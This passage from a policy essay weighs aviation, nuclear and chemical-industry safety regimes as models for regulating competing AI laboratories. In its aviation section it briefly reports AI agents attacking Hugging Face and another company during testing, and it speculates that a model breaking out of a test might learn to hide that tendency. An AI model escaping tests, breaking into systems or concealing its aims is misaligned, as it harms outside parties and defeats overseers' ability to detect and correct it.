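Airlines wanted their existing 737 pilots to move to the MAX after a short computer course, without expensive simulator time. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft, or $200 million on an order of 200 jets, if the FAA required simulator training. Boeing thus had a strong reason to present MCAS as a small change, and it persuaded the FAA to leave the system out of pilots' manuals. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* covers this under the heading "Gambling on Level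 B", which refers to the official name for the lighter training.

Boeing's own staff did much of the work of certifying the aircraft. The law lets the FAA delegate certification to a unit inside the company, whose members act for the agency while Boeing pays them. The FAA has little choice but to delegate much of this work because it has far fewer engineers. The travel blog View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power* (2026) says the agency has about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that nearly all manufacturers work this way, and that the committee criticised the FAA for deciding in Boeing's favour against the recommendations of its own inspectors.

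In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA estimated internally that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 more, bringing the total to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The United States followed two days later, after most other countries.

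The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure identified five main factors in its 737 MAX investigation, including pressure to compete with the A320neo and Boeing's influence over the FAA, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). One congressman described countdown clocks that managers had installed in conference rooms to keep the programme on schedule, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. In its own announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

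The case that competition contributed to the 737 MAX crashes rests mainly on Boeing's decision to re-engine the 737 after losing a large order to Airbus, and on its contract with Southwest, which would have cost Boeing money if pilots needed extra training. AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* calls the finding about pressure from Airbus the report's most glaring error and objects that it relied partly on newspaper articles. The evidence about the order and the contract does not depend on those articles. The staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and Indonesian investigators also found failures of maintenance and piloting in the first crash.

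The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, hundreds of times the average loss in Chalk's study even after adjusting for inflation. A company that foresaw such a penalty would have paid for a second sensor. The penalty did not deter Boeing because its decision-makers thought the danger was small, and the rules on training and delegation gave them a reason to keep thinking so.

### Tightening the rules and loosening them again

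Congress tightened certification in 2020. Manufacturers now have to document their safety assessments more fully and take more account of how pilots behave, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) explains. The law also required any airliner certified after December 2022 to have a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 10, the largest MAX, and said it might cancel the aircraft if it had to redesign the cockpit. Congress waived the requirement on condition that Boeing add other safety features across the MAX fleet. The waiver may have been sensible, since pilots who switch between different cockpit designs can make mistakes. It also showed that a firm with thousands of jobs and one serious rival can bargain over a rule that its own accidents made necessary.

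Officials also tried to loosen the FAA's control over Boeing. The agency had taken over final inspection of each new MAX in 2019 and each new 787, a larger Boeing jet, in 2022. According to View from the Wing, it tried to return the work to Boeing in 2023, and the transport department's inspector general later found that it had used no objective criteria. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not replaced four bolts. Nobody died, but the FAA capped Boeing's production and kept doing the inspections itself.

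The second attempt was more careful. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA inspected finished aircraft in alternate weeks, and the agency compared the results. FAA (2026) says that eight months of data showed similar quality in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's, so Boeing resumed issuing all the final certificates for the two models on 20 July 2026. The FAA still audits the factories. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in November that Boeing must pass such an audit before it can deliver aircraft from a new 737 production line.

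The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, more than nine years after Boeing unveiled it to compete with Airbus. It is the first airliner to go through the full process that Congress set up in 2020, and the FAA required an improved version of the kind of sensor that had failed in both crashes, according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). Customers still had 1,555 of the jets on order, with deliveries due in 2027, as KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026) reports, so the long delay for safety did not destroy the product. It helped that Boeing's customers had only one other large supplier, Airbus, which already had years of orders to fill.

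### Whether AI firms could learn the same way

In *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020), a study for the University of California, Berkeley, Will Hunt examined whether competition was pushing aviation companies to adopt AI recklessly. He found that they were moving slowly, partly because regulators had no good way to certify software whose behaviour is hard to predict. He also stressed that the industry had taken decades to build its safety record. Hunt was writing about AI inside aircraft, before the present race between AI laboratories, so his study is better evidence about the effects of strong certification than about how to create it.

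Aviation's methods depend on a large supply of accidents and near misses. A regulator needs about three million flights without a fatal crash to be 95 per cent sure that the risk is below one in a million per flight, and the world's airlines fly that many in a month. People would have to watch AI for 300 years without a disaster to be equally sure that its yearly risk of catastrophe is below 1 per cent, but the systems would change within months.

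The aviation industry, like banking, survives its failures, though it does not always correct a fault after the first one. The Lion Air crash revealed the fault in MCAS, but regulators grounded the aircraft only after a second crash. An AI catastrophe might leave no opportunity to correct what caused it.

Smaller AI accidents fit the aviation pattern better. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left records from which outside investigators could reconstruct the attack. A confidential reporting system like NASA's could collect such cases from every laboratory, including escapes that did no harm. But preventing a repeat may be harder than in aviation, where investigators who find a cracked window frame can have every similar aircraft repaired. After an AI model breaks out of a test, investigators may not know why it tried, or whether further training has removed the tendency or only taught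 the model to hide it.

AI firms would also find it easier to share warnings than to agree on a slower pace. A firm that tells its rivals how an AI agent escaped loses little business, much like an airline that reports a misleading chart. But if it delays a model, its rivals have time to win its customers, which puts it closer to Boeing's position in 2011.

Certification before release would ease competitive pressure if it applied to every AI laboratory, but it would have to start earlier than it does in aviation. An uncertified airliner on a test flight endangers little more than its crew and whatever is below it, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company while OpenAI was still testing them.

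## How nuclear operators and chemical makers policed themselves

American nuclear operators and chemical makers answer to government, but both industries also adopted self-regulation, writing and policing their own rules. Each did so after an accident at one company damaged all the others. Self-regulation seems to have worked for the nuclear operators, but it achieved much less for the chemical makers.

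### The institute that followed Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped. A similar valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with the same type of reactor, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the crew in Pennsylvania.

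After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, stopped licensing new reactors for months and ordered costly changes at existing ones, including those run by companies that had no part in the accident. Before the end of the year, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes their position: a company could run its own reactors perfectly and still lose its business because of another company's mistake.

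Roughly every two years, a team from the institute spends about two weeks at each plant. Some of its members work for other operators, so they know what a well-run plant looks like. The institute rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5, and keeps its report confidential so that staff will speak openly. According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst at a closed session each year.

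A bad rating also costs money. Operators insure their plants through a company they own together, which requires them to belong to the institute and considers its ratings when setting premiums. Federal law makes them share the bill for harm to the public as well. If an accident exhausts the responsible plant's own insurance, every operator may have to pay up to about $160 million for each of its reactors. (Trout's proposed insurer for AI developers would work in much the same way.)

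The institute cannot close a plant, but the NRC can. In 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then sent the owner a scathing letter about its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Both reactors stayed shut for more than two years. King and Lenox (2000) report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the institute has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

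### How much credit the institute deserves

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. They produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. A sudden shutdown puts extreme stress on equipment, which makes a serious accident more likely, according to *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996).

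It is hard to say how much of this the institute achieved, because the NRC tightened its own rules on training, control rooms and emergency procedures in the same years, and operators gained experience. Every operator joined the institute, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with.

Fewer shutdowns also do not prove that a meltdown has become less likely. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither the institute nor the NRC had caught the corrosion, and the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection by several weeks.

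Some critics thought the regulator was too weak for the arrangement to be safe. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by POGO, a group that monitors the American government, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the commission had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". Rees considered much the same arrangement a surprising success.

### When reactor owners began to compete

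For the institute's first two decades, most American utilities did not compete for customers. Each had a local monopoly, and state officials set its prices to cover its costs and a reasonable profit. A utility could teach another how to prevent a fire without losing business, and it could usually recover the cost of better maintenance from its customers.

Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that earned only what the market would pay. Hausman (2014) compared those reactors with the ones that remained under price regulation and found that the sold reactors were no less safe, and perhaps safer. They had fewer fires, serious enforcement actions and unplanned changes in power, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

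The reactors' new owners had a strong reason to avoid shutdowns. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue each day it is closed, and saves little by not running because its fuel is cheap. A utility with guaranteed prices had less to lose from a shutdown. Hausman cites work by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, who found that reactors' output rose by 10 percentage points after the sales, so the owners do not seem to have improved safety by running the reactors less.

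However, the evidence that competition improved safety is weak. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. The estimated benefit became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009.

Hausman adds that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that owners have too little reason to prevent one because the law limits their liability. She thinks her result depends on a strict regulator that can close unsafe plants. The result might not hold for a plant near the end of its life, whose owner has few future profits to protect.

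Reactor owners also compete with one another much less than AI developers do. A reactor owner cannot win the whole market by getting ahead of the others, and skipping an inspection would gain it a few days of sales at most.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. King and Lenox report that, in the industry's polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. The industry's main American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

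The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. King and Lenox note that a company could meet the requirement for continuing reductions in waste by using less paper in its offices. Each member judged its own progress and reported it to the association. In what one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist" approach, the association never expelled a member for falling short.

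King and Lenox tested the programme using the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Members polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same lines of business. After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 among members.

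Members also improved more slowly than similar firms, though the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms. They are therefore more confident that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it down. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a chemical company could point to real progress that the programme had not caused.

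Comparing members with non-members can mislead if the firms that join are those that find pollution hardest to reduce. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, partly addressed this by using data on each firm's other plants. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade its owner to join, but would not directly change emissions at the company's plant in Louisiana. Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with a similar non-member's. Plants were cutting pollution by an average of 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset about four years of reductions.

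That figure may be too high. In an earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no significant average effect, and their margin of error included reductions of no more than 2 per cent.

The programme did better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A different method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Members may have followed the advice that also served their own interests, since an explosion damages the company's own factory and makes the news, whereas the neighbours bear most of the harm from steady emissions.

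### Why members could leave the work to others

Suppose a cleaner process would cost a chemical company $10 million and improve the industry's reputation, which would be worth $100 million to the industry as a whole. A company with 1 per cent of the industry would gain only $1 million, so it would rather keep its old process and free ride on the reputation that other companies pay to improve. A company with 15 per cent would gain $15 million and might pay for the process even if nobody else did, which helps explain why large, well-known firms were especially likely to join Responsible Care.

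Membership could also make free riding easier. King and Lenox describe the programme as a possible "smoke screen". If careful and careless companies display the same badge, customers and campaigners find it harder to tell them apart. A company with a poor record then has more reason to join and less reason to improve afterwards. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, argues that the problem arises because the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails.

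### Adding outside auditors

The association tried to fix this by requiring independent certification starting in 2005. Every member had to pass an audit of its headquarters and some of its plants by the end of 2007, and renew its certificate every three years after that.

Certification seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members' plants with others before and after the change. It found no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, a study of 1,460 plants over much the same period, found no significant effect on accidents.

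The auditors checked whether each company had a system for managing safety and pollution, not whether its emissions were below a set limit, so a company with thorough plans could pass despite high emissions. Certification also had less to add as government rules came to cover more of Responsible Care's original activities. The share covered rose from 13 per cent in 1988 to 75 per cent by 2002, according to a 2013 draft of a study by Vidovic and colleagues.

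### Why the nuclear programme had more force

| | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care before certification | Responsible Care after certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The institute's staff and people from other plants | Mostly the member itself | Independent auditors |
| What they check | How well the plant runs | Progress in adopting the practices | Whether a management system is in place |
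| What a poor performer risks | Embarrassment, higher premiums and closure by the NRC | Gentle pressure | Loss of its certificate |
| Whether members competed for customers | Mostly not, until the late 1990s | Yes | Yes |

Self-policing deters neglect only if the association is likely to discover it and willing to punish it. Suppose a company saves $5 million by neglecting safety and would lose $20 million if the association expelled it. If companies report on themselves and the association has only a 5 per cent chance of finding out, the expected penalty is $1 million and neglect pays. If inspectors raise that chance to 60 per cent, the expected penalty is $12 million and neglect no longer pays. But if the association never expels anybody, neglect pays even under perfect inspection. A reactor owner who could lose $350 million in revenue from a year's closure has reason to take care even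 if the chance of closure is only 2 per cent, because the expected loss is still $7 million.

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King similarly finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and evaluate members clearly and impartially. A trade association is badly placed to do this alone, because its members fund it and competition law may limit how far it can punish them.

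Competition made the chemical makers' task harder. If a company earns $50 on each tonne of solvent and a cleaner process adds $20 a tonne to its costs, it gives up 40 per cent of its profit unless its rivals adopt the process too. Nuclear utilities rarely faced that choice when they founded their institute. Many reactor owners later had to compete, but safety at reactors did not measurably worsen. By then the institute was well established, and the NRC could still close a plant. The nuclear record therefore suggests that self-regulation can survive competition if it is backed by a regulator, though it does not show that fierce competitors could have built such a system themselves.

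AI firms, like nuclear operators, are few and depend on each other to be careful, but they compete more directly than the operators did in 1979. Evaluators embedded in AI laboratories could inspect them as the institute inspects nuclear plants, and firms could share the results as airlines share reports of near misses. Somebody would still have to act on a bad result, such as a regulator with the power to stop a training run. The White House accord's internal controls and audits look more like certified Responsible Care than the institute's inspections, because a laboratory could have excellent procedures and still build a dangerous model. Evaluators would have to judge how the models behave and how well the safeguards work, which is harder than counting a reactor's shutdowns. Neither industry's programme asked members to expand more slowly, so even the nuclear institute's success is better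 evidence that rivals can help each other be careful than that they can agree to slow down.
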